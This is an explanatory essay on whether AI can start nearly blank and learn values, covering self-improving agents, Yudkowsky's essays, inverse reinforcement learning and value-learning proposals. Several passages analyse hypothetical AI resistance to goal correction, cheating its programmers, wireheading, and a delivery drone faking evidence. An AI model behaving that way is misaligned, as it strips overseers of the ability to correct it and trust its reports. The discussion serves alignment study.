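After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks on the main benchmark, the best agents could do much more than the first one. For example, they had given themselves more precise editing tools and learned to try a task several times and choose the best attempt. SWE-bench contains problems from real software projects, and Polyglot contains exercises in several programming languages.

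| Test of the best agent | Language model | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved and tested on SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Same agent with another model | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Same agent with a newer model | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Evolved and tested on Polyglot | o3-mini | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Evolved on SWE-bench, tested on Polyglot | | 14.2% | 28.9% |
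| Evolved on Polyglot, tested on SWE-bench | | 20.0% | 24.5% |

Two control experiments show what the loop contributed. In one, the original agent made all the changes, so improved agents never improved others, and the gains soon tapered off. This is close to the comparison Chen and colleagues ask for, between an earlier and a later version of the improver. In the other, the system kept only its latest version, and one bad change made later progress harder. With the full archive, the best agent on SWE-bench had two ancestors that scored worse than their parents. Minsky had warned that a program would get stuck if it accepted only immediate improvements, and the archive is a simple way to avoid this.

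The Darwin Gödel Machine's designers wrote little code for the first agent, but its language model gives it far more initial content than any of the game-playing programs. That content mattered a lot, since the same evolved software added 40.5 percentage points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and only 10 with o3-mini. Zhang and colleagues say the system is limited by what its language model can do. They suggest that a later version could rewrite its own training script to update the model, but they did not try this because training such models is expensive.

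The rules for choosing agents and keeping the archive also stayed fixed, so people still controlled the outermost procedure, as they had in AutoML-Zero. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that two less restricted systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. It also says that a workable Gödel machine remained out of reach until powerful agents based on language models arrived. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by a measure for whole branches of the family tree rather than each agent's own score.

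### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced in May, evolves programs to solve problems that people give it. It keeps a population of programs, and a language model changes some of the better ones (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). An evaluator, which the user usually supplies, then scores the results.

AutoML-Zero worked in much the same way, but it made its changes at random and had to test trillions of programs. A language model has been trained on a lot of code, so the changes it suggests are much more likely to make sense. One of AlphaEvolve's results is a faster way to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of numbers. The method taught in school needs 4³ = 64 multiplications. A trick published by Volker Strassen in 1969 reduces this to 7² = 49 when applied twice. *AlphaEvolve* reports a method with 48 that works for complex numbers. Google DeepMind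 says the system has also made the company's data centres, chip design and AI training more efficient, so a text-trained system has helped to improve the process that produces such systems.

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve's users still have to supply a problem statement and a first program, usually a naive one. Subject experts spent many months discovering constraints they had not thought to mention and adjusting the scoring until AlphaEvolve produced valid solutions.

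A system can also contribute to AI research without any human text. The system that discovered Disco57 did so, but it could search only for learning rules, while AlphaEvolve can work on any problem for which somebody can write a first program and an evaluator. Developers have put most of their money and effort into language models, so this difference is better evidence of which approach works now than of which would have worked with equal investment.

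### Has mathematics settled the question?

In mathematics, at least, a system can start with human text and go beyond what people know. Silver and Sutton wrote in 2025 that under the usual way of training language models, "agents cannot go beyond existing human knowledge", but *AlphaEvolve* reports improvements on the best known methods for 14 problems in multiplying tables of numbers, including the 4 × 4 case. Its language models cannot simply have copied these methods from human text, because nobody had found them.

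These results are consistent with Silver and Sutton's main claim, that imitation in isolation would not be enough. AlphaEvolve does more than imitate. Its evaluator gives the kind of grounded score they recommend, in which a strange method can do as well as a familiar one. Developers also train language models with a great deal of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Silver and Sutton could fairly count the results as a success for learning from experience. But the results do undermine the further idea that a system must discard human knowledge, or never have it, to surpass people.

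Nobody has published a comparison that would show how much each ingredient contributed. Researchers could run one by giving a pretrained model and a blank one the same computing power and the same proof checker. In the nearest real case, AlphaGo Zero, which learned only from self-play, beat AlphaGo Master, which had also learned from human games. But Go has a small set of legal moves, and every game ends with a result. A blank model learning mathematics would have a much harder start, because a random string of symbols is almost never a proof of anything interesting. In the work on Absolute Zero, the gains from self-made exercises depended heavily on the starting model, which also suggests that pretraining contributes a lot.

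Sutton also replies that mathematics is a special case. He told Patel that working out the consequences of assumptions is like ordinary planning, whereas the facts of the physical world have to be learned. A system can check a million proofs in a computer, but it may have to wait months to see whether a drug works. This limits what we can conclude from mathematics about biology or engineering. But it doesn't favour a blank start, because a system has more reason to read about past experiments when new ones are slow and expensive.

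According to The Decoder, Sutton argued in June 2026 that generative AI cannot make real discoveries because it cannot evaluate its own outputs. AlphaEvolve avoids this problem by attaching an evaluator to the language model. But people usually write the evaluator, so the criticism still applies where nobody knows how to write a good one.

### Squirrels, evolution and the cost of starting blank

Sutton's other main argument is based on how animals and infants learn. He told Patel that squirrels don't go to school, and that nobody gives an infant examples of how to move its eyes. He thinks that someone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, with language as a thin layer on top. Patel objected that people can't work out for themselves how to hunt and prepare a seal in the Arctic, and have to copy their elders. Sutton agreed, but called such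 copying a small addition to learning by trial and error.

Andrej Karpathy argued in 2025 that animals are a poor model for a blank learner because evolution has already prepared them. In his view, pretraining stands in for evolution. Zador's examples of colts and deer mice support the claim about animals. If an engineer wants to copy the squirrel, the five pages of code would have to replace both its genome and its brain.

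The second half, which compares pretraining to evolution, is looser. Evolution selected genes by their results, since animals with bad genes left fewer descendants. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people wrote, whether or not it was true or useful. The genome's limited capacity may also have favoured general rules, while a large language model can memorise many details. Like evolution, pretraining probably gives later learning a starting point, but the content is different and includes human errors.

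Even if Sutton is right, a blank start might be necessary only once. He pointed out to Patel that every child has to learn about the world from the beginning, whereas a digital agent could pass on what it had learned by being copied. He expects copying to save far more effort than learning from people would. The first agent might need an enormous amount of experience, but each of its successors would start with everything it had learned, and would be no more blank than a pretrained language model.

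## Can a system that starts with no values learn good ones?

AlphaZero, AutoML-Zero and the other nearly blank programs learned a great deal, but people gave them their goals. Some people hope that a blank AI could learn good goals too, as a child does, if kind and occasionally strict people brought it up. Yudkowsky often heard this proposal, and in 2008 he published two essays explaining why he thinks it would fail.

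### Raising an AI like a child

*Detached Lever Fallacy* takes its name from an old science-fiction programme that Yudkowsky had only heard about. The heroes capture an alien ship that can dematerialise, remove the lever that controls this, and install it in their own ship, which can then dematerialise too. A real lever does nothing without the machinery it is attached to. Yudkowsky thinks a kind upbringing is like the lever, and that it works on a human child only because of the machinery the child inherits. People tend to overlook machinery that everybody shares, as they also do with intelligence.

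His argument has three premises:

1. A child who grows up kind is responding to its upbringing through machinery that evolution built.
2. A trait that appears only under certain conditions needs more machinery than the same trait would need if it always appeared.
3. A blank program has no such machinery unless its designers put it there.

He concludes that a kind upbringing will not make a blank program kind. An AI that only wants to maximise the number of paperclips would still want that after being raised by loving parents.

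Yudkowsky illustrates the second premise with fur. An animal that grows a thick coat only in cold weather needs genes for the coat, and also genes for sensing the cold and for connecting the two. Someone who sees the coat appear may attribute it entirely to the weather. Culture works in a similar way, since a lizard lacks the genes it would need to learn from human culture. Children who grow up among adults speaking a mixture of half-formed languages develop a creole, a true language with a full grammar that the adults never used, so they aren't simply copying what they hear. Yudkowsky infers that it would be easier to program an AI to be nice whatever happens than to become nice if its parents are.

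The second premise is the weakest. A conditional response can have a short description if it is general enough, such as "copy the people around you". A program with that rule would respond to kind people with kind behaviour, even if its code listed none. Language models have learned from text to imitate many of the human-like emotional responses that Yudkowsky assumed programmers would have to write line by line. But the rule to copy is still initial content, and a program with cruel parents would copy them just as well. Designers therefore have to build in some way of responding to an upbringing, even if they may not have to build in human emotions.

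This weaker conclusion requires only that babies inherit a way of responding to how others treat them. It doesn't require them to be born with a preference for good behaviour, which the 37 laboratories failed to find.

### Learning to cooperate out of need

Another reply is that an AI wouldn't need inherited kindness, because any agent that depends on others will learn that cooperation benefits it. Suppose two agents each earn 3 points a round while both cooperate. An agent that betrays its partner earns 5 points that round, but the partner then stops cooperating, and both earn 1 point in every later round. If each round has a 90 per cent chance of being followed by another, steady cooperation earns 30 points on average and betrayal earns 14. A learner that tried both would learn to cooperate, even if it cared only about its own points.

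The result depends on how long the agents expect to need each other. If the chance of another round falls to 40 per cent, cooperation earns 5 points and betrayal about 5.7. A self-improving AI might need people less as it became more capable, so it could learn to cooperate early on and to stop later. Yudkowsky wrote in *Creating Friendly AI* that designers should plan for an AI with far more power than humanity, to which the usual reasoning about mutual advantage might not apply.

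He also considered a bargain in which a hostile AI gives up its plans and receives an equal citizen's share of the solar system, then about one six-billionth. Most people would accept, because extra wealth matters less to someone who already has plenty. But an AI might value the whole solar system at exactly six billion times one share. It would then prefer to fight if its chance of winning was better than one in six billion, provided that it would lose only its share if it failed.

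Cooperation out of need may be useful while an AI is weak. But it would make the AI's behaviour depend on the balance of power, which people usually hope good values will prevent.

### Could reason alone reveal what is right?

Moral rationalists hold that reason alone can reveal what is right. If so, a sufficiently intelligent AI might work out morality for itself, as it might work out the prime numbers. Yudkowsky says that he once hoped for something like this. In *No Universally Compelling Arguments* he argues against it as follows:

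1. A mind is a physical system, and it accepts an argument only if something inside it produces the acceptance.
2. For any mind that accepts a given argument, somebody could build another that is the same except that it rejects the argument.
3. Therefore no argument persuades every possible mind.

To illustrate the second step, Yudkowsky imagines a mind that signals agreement when one of its transistors puts out +3 volts. An engineer could build a copy with a little grey man under a trapdoor, who climbs out at that moment and changes the output to −3. He concludes that "compulsion is not a property of arguments, it is a property of minds".

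A learner with no prior cannot generalise, so removing a mind's assumptions would not make it a fairer judge. Yudkowsky compares a mind without assumptions to a rock. Similarly, a moral argument would have no effect on an AI with no disposition to respond to moral considerations.

He also offers a counting argument, which is less convincing. About 2 to the power of a trillion minds fit into a trillion bits, so a claim about all of them has that many chances to be false. But some claims are true of all of them for a good reason, such as the claim that each fits into a trillion bits. A rationalist would say that moral truths are compelling to all minds for a good reason too. The grey man is a better argument because it shows how to build a mind that doesn't find them compelling.

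A moral rationalist can accept the grey man and still disagree. An engineer could build a calculator that gets arithmetic wrong, but that wouldn't make arithmetic a matter of opinion. Yudkowsky's argument applies to mathematics and science as much as to ethics, so it doesn't show that morality is subjective, and he doesn't claim that it does. The rationalist needs to claim only that every mind that reasons well would reach the same moral conclusions, and a mind with a grey man in it does not reason well.

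But an AI might discover what is right and still not do it. A paperclip-maximising AI could accept a proof that paperclips are worthless and go on making them, because its goal was never to make whatever is worthwhile. The rationalist may answer that a fully rational mind acts on what it knows to be right. That makes a motive part of the definition of rationality, so an AI could be brilliant at physics and engineering without being rational in this sense. Designers who relied on moral rationalism would therefore be assuming both that reason can find moral truths and that any AI capable of finding them would act on them.

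A commenter on the essay, who leaned towards moral realism, suggested telling the AI a great deal about what humans think is right and letting it work out who is correct. The commenter feared that people might otherwise force their own mistakes on a superior mind. Yudkowsky asked what code would run while the AI made that judgement, and where the code would come from. The commenter replied that other code might have written it in response to data from the world, in a way no human could trace back to the programmers. A seed AI may well develop this way, but its designers would still have to write the first code, and that code would influence which data changed the AI's morality.

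### Deciding well, learning to decide well, and wanting to learn

In *Creating Friendly AI*, seven years earlier, Yudkowsky had named the three tasks of building a beneficial AI content, acquisition and structure:

| Problem | What the designer has to achieve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The AI makes a particular decision correctly | It refuses to help with a murder |
| Acquisition | The AI is able to learn what is right | It can work out from people's answers why murder is wrong |
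| Structure | The AI wants to learn what is right | It treats a correction as a reason to change its goals |

Yudkowsky thinks acquisition is probably harder than structure in absolute terms. But any AI intelligent enough to be dangerous must already be good at learning in general, and a more intelligent AI could learn values better if it wanted to. He suggests that with an excellent structure, even programmers with no theory of ethics might succeed by answering the AI's questions from gut instinct, though this could also go wrong unless the AI started with strong ideas about what to absorb.

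A fixed goal gives an AI a reason to resist correction, so intelligence alone doesn't solve the problem of structure. Suppose an AI has three goals and its programmers want to delete the third. If it lets them, its future self will pursue only two of its present goals instead of all three. Judged by its present goals, stopping them is better, and greater intelligence would only help it do so. An AI might still agree to change its goals in some cases, such as when its programmers threaten to destroy it, though Yudkowsky notes that it would do better still to cheat if it could get away with it.

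He illustrates the difference with a programmer who tells an AI to love its parents. The AI takes this to mean that it should turn the universe into copies of the programmer, who protests. What happens next depends on what the AI is ultimately trying to do:

| What the AI is trying to do | Response to the protest |
|---|---|
| Follow the instruction as it first understood it | It refuses to change, because changing would mean fewer copies |
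| Make the programmer satisfied with its goals | It plans to rewire the programmer's brain |
| Do what a sane programmer would want, using instructions as evidence | It accepts the correction, but has already converted the Midwest |
| The same, with added caution and practice in admitting mistakes | It asks before doing anything |

All four versions receive the same instruction and protest. Further explanation would not help with the first two. The first has no reason to care what the programmer meant, and the second would use the information to satisfy a rewired brain.

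A designer must build in the structure that lets an AI learn values. Suppose the designer leaves out the goal of learning values and hopes that the AI will pick it up from experience. Something in the AI must still determine which experiences change its goals. If its current goals determine this, the AI will usually favour keeping them. If a separate learning rule does, the designer has already supplied the structure, perhaps without noticing, because that rule determines what counts as a lesson.

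People can still put the structure in by training while the AI is too weak to resist, but Yudkowsky lists this among the optimistic assumptions that designers should avoid relying on. Once an AI understands its own goals and can edit them, a change will last only if the AI agrees with it. Yudkowsky was also unsure whether any amount of programming or training could give a very stupid seed a structure that would survive until it became superintelligent. So a seed may need to be intelligent enough for its makers to give it lasting values, but not so intelligent that it can resist them.

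### Why behaviour doesn't reveal what people want

Even an AI that wants to learn people's values has to infer them from evidence, most obviously from what people do. Inferring a reward function from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves that behaviour alone cannot determine what a person wants, even if the AI knows what that person would do in every possible situation.

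They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the scores from R into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and confusion. If π is the person's complete behaviour, then a pair fits when

p(R) = π.

The problem is that for any behaviour π and any reward function R, some planner produces π when given R. The proof takes one line, because a planner can produce π whatever R is.

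Imagine a woman who chooses tea over coffee, walks instead of taking the bus, and reads instead of watching television. At least three pairs explain her behaviour perfectly:

| Explanation | Planner | Score for tea, walking and reading | Score for coffee, the bus and television |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational pursuit of R | Choose the highest score | +1 | −1 |
| Perfectly irrational pursuit of −R | Choose the lowest score | −1 | +1 |
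| Reflex with no goal | Ignore the scores and follow a fixed list | 0 | 0 |

An AI that accepted the first explanation would bring her tea. One that accepted the second would bring her coffee, believing she had always wanted it and chosen wrongly every time. One that accepted the third would conclude that nothing it did could matter to her. Watching her longer wouldn't help, because each explanation can be extended to cover any new choice she makes.

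Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever an AI does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss. An AI that cannot rule out any reward function therefore cannot rule out a loss that large.

### Why simplicity doesn't pick the right explanation

The no-free-lunch theorem loses much of its force when simple hypotheses are more likely than complicated ones, but a preference for simplicity doesn't rule out the reflex or rational explanation here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity. Running a planner on its reward function produces the behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. Suppose the shortest description of everything the woman would do takes a billion bits. The reflex explanation adds a short instruction to follow that description,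 while the rational explanation adds an instruction to score each action +1 if she takes it and −1 otherwise. If each instruction takes 100 bits, both explanations are within about 100 bits of the simplest possible one.

A sensible explanation of a person's behaviour has to account for mistakes as well as goals. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several long nights. Most people would say that the student wanted to finish on time and underestimated the work. An AI that assumed the behaviour was rational might conclude that the student enjoys writing at night, and delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

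Armstrong and Mindermann argue that to get cases like this right, an explanation has to specify how large each bias is and when it occurs. In one experiment, reminding people of the last digits of their Social Security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and sometimes change their minds when they hear the case for another answer. All this would make the sensible pair more complex than the silly ones.

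This part of the argument is a conjecture, and it is open to doubt. Human behaviour comes from a brain, and if the brain contains wants and a faulty planner, the shortest way to describe the behaviour might be to describe those wants and that planner. The sensible explanation would then be complex, but no more complex than the behaviour. A similar argument would also seem to show that physicists cannot use simplicity to separate the laws of nature from the starting conditions, which most people would not accept.

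The problem of the reversed sign doesn't depend on the conjecture. Even the most sensible pair of planner and reward function can be reversed by putting a minus sign in front of the reward function and changing the planner to cancel it. The new pair predicts the same behaviour but implies that the person wants the opposite of everything they seem to want, and it is only a few bits longer or shorter. If it were ten bits longer, a simplicity prior would give it about a thousandth of the original pair's weight. But "choose the lowest score" takes about as much code as "choose the highest", and which pair is shorter depends on the programming language.

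The obvious fixes do not work either. Armstrong and Mindermann show that measures of simplicity that also count computing time still allow the silly explanations. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three pairs in the table, but not a mixture in which the woman is rational in some situations and acts by reflex in others.

### Adding a few assumptions

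People often agree when they judge each other's wants and mistakes. Since the theorem applies to people too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. They call these normative assumptions, because they concern what counts as reasonable behaviour and which desires are likely. This is close to Yudkowsky's point about inherited machinery. A child can learn what its parents want because it already interprets them in roughly the way they interpret each other.

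Some of the missing information might come from observing a person's brain. In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and decides to call, although he may have a stronger hand. She might want his money and think the odds favour her. Or she might be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and judge from his confidence that he will win. She makes the same decision in both cases, but her reasoning differs, so an AI that could read her thoughts could tell which motive she had. But it would first have to know what the signals in her brain mean, and that requires further assumptions.

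Shah and colleagues tested how much a few assumptions help a system learn an agent's goals from its behavior. They simulated agents that moved around a 14 × 14 grid in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some agents planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, too cautious or easily tempted by a nearby reward. Each kind also had a version that chose partly at random. The researchers trained a neural network to infer from the agents' behavior both how they planned and what their goals were, always assuming that an agent plans the same way on similar grids. They then measured how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect if it relied on the network's estimate of those goals.

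| Further assumption | Share of the possible reward, on average |
|---|---|
| None | 2.6% |
| The agent plans perfectly | 67.0% |
| The agent is rational apart from random errors | 79.7% |
| The agent is close to rational, and the network can adjust this from the data | 86.4% |
| The goals are known for 7,000 of the 8,000 examples | 89.5% |

Assuming that the agent was close to rational raised the result from almost nothing to 86.4 per cent. But the network without that assumption was better at predicting what the agents would do. On new grids it predicted 72.4 per cent of a perfect planner's moves, compared with 63.6 per cent for the network with the assumption. The network without it had learned how the agents behaved but almost nothing about what they wanted, as one would expect from the theorem. Testing an AI's predictions of human behaviour is therefore a poor way to find out whether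 it has understood human values.

The experiment used simulated agents, and real people don't have the same biases in every task. The networks were also imprecise planners. When the agent planned perfectly, an exact model of its planning recovered 98.1 per cent of the reward, and the learned planners recovered about 87 per cent. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, designers would have to combine learning with what they already know about human biases.

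### How accurate must the assumptions be?

Later work suggests that the added assumptions can be few but must be quite accurate. A common one is that people choose better options more often, with probabilities that follow a particular formula. If that is exactly true, an AI can recover a reward function that ranks every possible course of action correctly. But *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a very mild error in the assumed model of behaviour can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward.

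For example, if someone chooses tea 51 per cent of the time, the formula implies a slight preference for tea. If a habit that the model leaves out lowers the figure to 49 per cent, the formula implies a slight preference for coffee. The person may hardly care, but an AI that maximises the inferred reward would always serve coffee. Skalse and Abate do not expect anyone ever to have a model of human behaviour free of such errors. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), they work out exactly how far a person may depart from each standard model before the inference fails.

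Irrational choices can also reveal a person's preferences when the model of the irrationality is right. Someone who picks tea 70 per cent of the time, coffee 20 per cent and water 10 per cent reveals how they rank all three, while someone who always picked their favourite would reveal only which one they like best. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) cites earlier work which found that an accurate model of someone's systematic irrationality can make it possible to infer their preferences better than if they were perfectly rational.

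Other researchers have asked what an AI can learn from people who are still learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner who starts out making poor choices and improves. It proves that some methods of inferring the learner's preferences are guaranteed to work under certain assumptions about the improvement, and that in other cases no such guarantee is possible.

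More varied evidence helps with some kinds of ambiguity. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2022 proof that watching someone in environments that work differently enough can yield a reward function that carries over to new environments, even if other reward functions also fit the person's behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem remains, because a reversed planner with a reversed reward function fits that behavior in every environment.

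*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) finds a similar problem with people who use AI systems. A biased user in one environment can behave exactly like an unbiased user in another where the rewards have a different scale. For example, somebody who gives too much weight to good news may act like somebody who has received better news. The paper therefore turns from observation to intervention, in which the system changes something about the user's situation and watches the response.

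## How little value content would be enough?

A designer who has to build some value content into a seed AI might keep it short by telling the AI where to find good values instead of listing them. In Bostrom's example, somebody writes down a set of values, seals the paper in an envelope, and gives an AI the goal of maximising whatever the paper describes. This goal fits into one sentence, however long the list is. The AI has never seen the paper, but it has a reason to find out what is written on it, and until then it can rely on guesses about what people tend to write.

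That sentence can be short only because its reader already knows what paper, people and values are. A nearly blank seed lacks that knowledge, so the length of the instruction is a poor measure of how much the designer has to supply.

### Dewey's value learner

In *Learning what to value*, Dewey (2011) expressed the strategy as a formula. He wanted an alternative to reinforcement learning, because an agent that maximises a reward signal may pursue the signal instead of what it stands for. In the extreme case, called wireheading, the agent takes control of the signal and rewards itself. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* adds that such an agent may never become superintelligent, because it has no model of itself and so can't protect or improve its own hardware. This claim seems too strong, since a reward learner could presumably learn a model of itself, much as MuZero learned a model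 of its games.

Dewey's agent resembles AIXI, according to *Value learning*, LessWrong's entry on the subject. But where AIXI has a reward signal, Dewey's agent has a pool of possible utility functions, each of which scores every possible history of actions and observations. In simplified form, the agent values an action *a* at

Σₕ P(h | past, a) × Σᵤ P(U | h) × U(h).

Here *h* is a possible complete history. The first probability is how likely *h* is if the agent takes action *a*. The second is how likely the utility function *U* is to be the right one, given everything that happens in *h*.

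*Value learners & wireheading* gives the example of a drone that delivers a sandwich to the customer's office or home. Suppose the drone estimates a 70 per cent chance that the customer is at the office, and a sandwich in the right place is worth 10 points. Flying straight to the office is then worth 7 points on average. If asking first loses 1 point through delay, it is worth 9, so the drone asks without needing to be programmed to ask questions.

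The formula leaves most of the difficulty in P(U | h), the rule that connects evidence to values. Suppose the drone is near the office, flying to the customer's home loses 3 points, and asking where to deliver loses none. Asking honestly is then worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 7 = 9.1 points. But if the rule accepts any message from the customer's phone as proof, the drone can get 10 points by faking a message that puts the customer at the office. A better rule would ignore evidence that the drone had planted, but somebody would have to write it. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that people's behaviour fits any reward function under some assumption about how they plan, so the drone couldn't work out the rule only by watching its customers.

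### A robot that knows it doesn't know

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats value learning as a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, but only the person knows θ, a number or list of numbers that determines what earns it. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and learns about θ from what the person does. It doesn't adopt the person's desires as its own, so a robot that sees somebody reach for coffee every morning should learn to bring them coffee rather than to want coffee itself.

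In one example, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. The person can make two items, and the robot can then make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. Suppose the person makes two staples if θ is below ⅓, two paperclips if it is above ⅔, and one of each otherwise. The robot does best by acting on its average estimate of θ.

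| What the person makes | Robot's average estimate of θ | Expected value of 90 paperclips | Expected value of 50 of each | Expected value of 90 staples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1/2 | 45 | 50 | 45 |
| Two staples | 1/6 | 15 | 50 | 75 |
| One of each | 1/2 | 45 | 50 | 45 |
| Two paperclips | 5/6 | 75 | 50 | 15 |

The robot can expect 50 points without watching the person and 66.7 after watching once. If it knew θ exactly, it could expect 67.8. So a single observation gives it nearly all the benefit of knowing θ, provided that the designers have set up the problem correctly.

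The person also has a reason to teach. Suppose her θ is 0.49, so she likes staples very slightly more than paperclips. If she thought only of her own two items, she would make two staples, worth 1.02 points. A robot that expected this would conclude that θ was below a half and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 points. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02 points, but the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50 points. In a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that demonstrations designed to teach worked better than those by an expert who ignored the robot. The robot also learned most when it expected its teacher to be good but imperfect. It learned nothing if it expected random behaviour, and if it expected perfection, too many different preferences would have led to the same path.

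They conclude that designers should avoid putting a specific purpose into a machine and should build machines that "provably converge to the right purpose as they go along". But a machine can converge only on preferences that its designers allowed for. If the person in the example also dislikes the noise of the paperclip machine, and no value of θ covers noise, the robot will never learn this from anything she does. The robot also needs a correct model of how she chooses, and she may not follow the mathematically recommended strategy.

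### Wishes that nobody has yet

In Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, an AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, and would act only where those wishes largely agree. If someone asks for box A because they think it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, the AI would hand over box B. This is much harder to apply to someone who might give up a religion or a career if they knew more.

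All three proposals let designers leave out the values themselves, but each needs other content in their place:

| Proposal | What designers can leave out | What they still have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Dewey's value learner | Which utility function is right | The pool of utility functions, the rule that connects evidence to values, and a prior over possible worlds |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | What the person prefers | Who the person is, the range of possible preferences with their probabilities, and a model of how people choose |
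| Coherent extrapolated volition | What anybody wants, now or later | Whose wishes count, what counts as knowing more or thinking better, and how to combine wishes that conflict |

Much of the last column can be stated briefly in English. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares warns that a superintelligent machine will do what its makers programmed it to do, which may poorly match what they intended. His example is a system that has to cure cancer by eliminating cancerous cells from a human body, which cremation would also achieve.

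### Stating a goal before the seed has the concepts

A programmer can write a goal only in terms of things the program represents. A small seed starts without a concept of a person, let alone of what a person would want on reflection, and it will probably replace its model of the world several times as it learns. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, asks what happens to an agent's goal when its ontology changes. An ontology is the set of things and states that the agent's model of the world contains. If the new ontology lacks the things the goal mentions, the agent can no longer use the goal to decide what to do.

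His example is an agent that has learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects, or at all.

Programmers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the agent's inputs, which stay the same whatever it learns. AIXI's reward is one such input. De Blanc rejects this solution because people care about what happens in the world, and the reward is only a proxy that the agent may try to manipulate.

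He suggests that the programmer define the goal for one simple ontology and let a procedure translate it into any other. In his test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places.

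The procedure searches for the translation that makes the two models best predict each other's behaviour. It matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, and split the new middle place about evenly between the two old middle places. The agent's goal is therefore still to stand at the right-hand end. If its goal had been the place just to the left of that end, the same translation would have scored the equivalent new place 1 and the middle about 0.5, which also seems sensible.

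The translation worked because the two corridors were nearly the same and the agent's senses and movements hadn't changed. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large ontologies. Even in the corridor, the search sometimes settled on worse translations, and he reports the best of ten runs. A seed that began with moving shapes and ended up with a theory of psychology would have much less in common between its old and new ontologies to match. Translating "do what this person would want" from an ontology that never contained a person would be especially hard.

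### The timing problem

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes a difficulty with waiting until the seed has good concepts before giving it its real goals. At first the system may be too simple to represent human values, and by the time it can represent them, it may be able to stop anyone from changing the goals it already has. Its makers could give it simple temporary goals as a scaffold and replace them later, but the system would treat the temporary goals as its own.

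The makers have to act after the seed can grasp the relevant values and before it can resist correction. Suppose it reaches the first threshold when it is 8 times as capable as at the start, and the second when it is 32 times as capable. The makers then have two months if its capability doubles every month, but only two days if it doubles every day. If the seed can resist correction before it can grasp the values, they have no time. Nobody knows where either threshold lies, and a seed with few concepts but great skill at rewriting code might well reach the second one first.

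A system can cause problems without openly resisting changes to its values. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) argues that an agent's existing values affect how willingly it learns new ones and whether it manipulates the process. The paper also describes an "indifferent" agent that avoids this problem. One way to make an agent indifferent is to give it a reward equal to what it would lose by changing. If it expects 100 points under its present goals and 60 after a change, a 40-point bonus for changing removes its reason to prevent the change. But the agent then also has no reason to protect its makers' ability to change it, so it might let that ability disappear through neglect.

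The pointer strategy was meant to solve the timing problem, because an agent that wants to learn a person's values will treat a correction as useful evidence. This works only if the seed can understand the pointer from the beginning. If it can't, its makers could use a cruder pointer, such as "whatever the source of the signals on this keyboard wants". But a seed that took this literally might later find it easier to replace the person with another source, such as a program it wrote to press the keys, with goals that are easy to satisfy.

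### Did evolution manage with crude rewards?

Humans seem to have solved these problems. They start life without the concept of another person's welfare, and most come to care about it. They also keep their values when their picture of the world changes. For example, children who learn that animals are made of cells still love their dogs.

Alex Turner, then a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argues in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) that people develop their values with very little inherited value content. He compares the genome with an engineer who wants an AI to value trees. The engineer could reward the AI for the number of trees it believes exist if she knew which part of its network represented trees. Nobody can know this before training, because the AI hasn't formed the concept yet. If the cortex also learns from scratch, the genome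 likewise cannot encode a circuit that fires when a person thinks about death, because it cannot specify in advance where in the brain that thought will occur.

The genome can specify circuits attached to the senses, since nerve fibres from the eye arrive at predictable places:

| Circuits the genome could specify, on Turner's view | Circuits it could not specify |
|---|---|
| A detector for cute faces that produces a reward | A detector for thoughts about one's family |
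| Other reactions to direct sensory signals | A detector for cheating on a partner, or for being the victim of a fraud |
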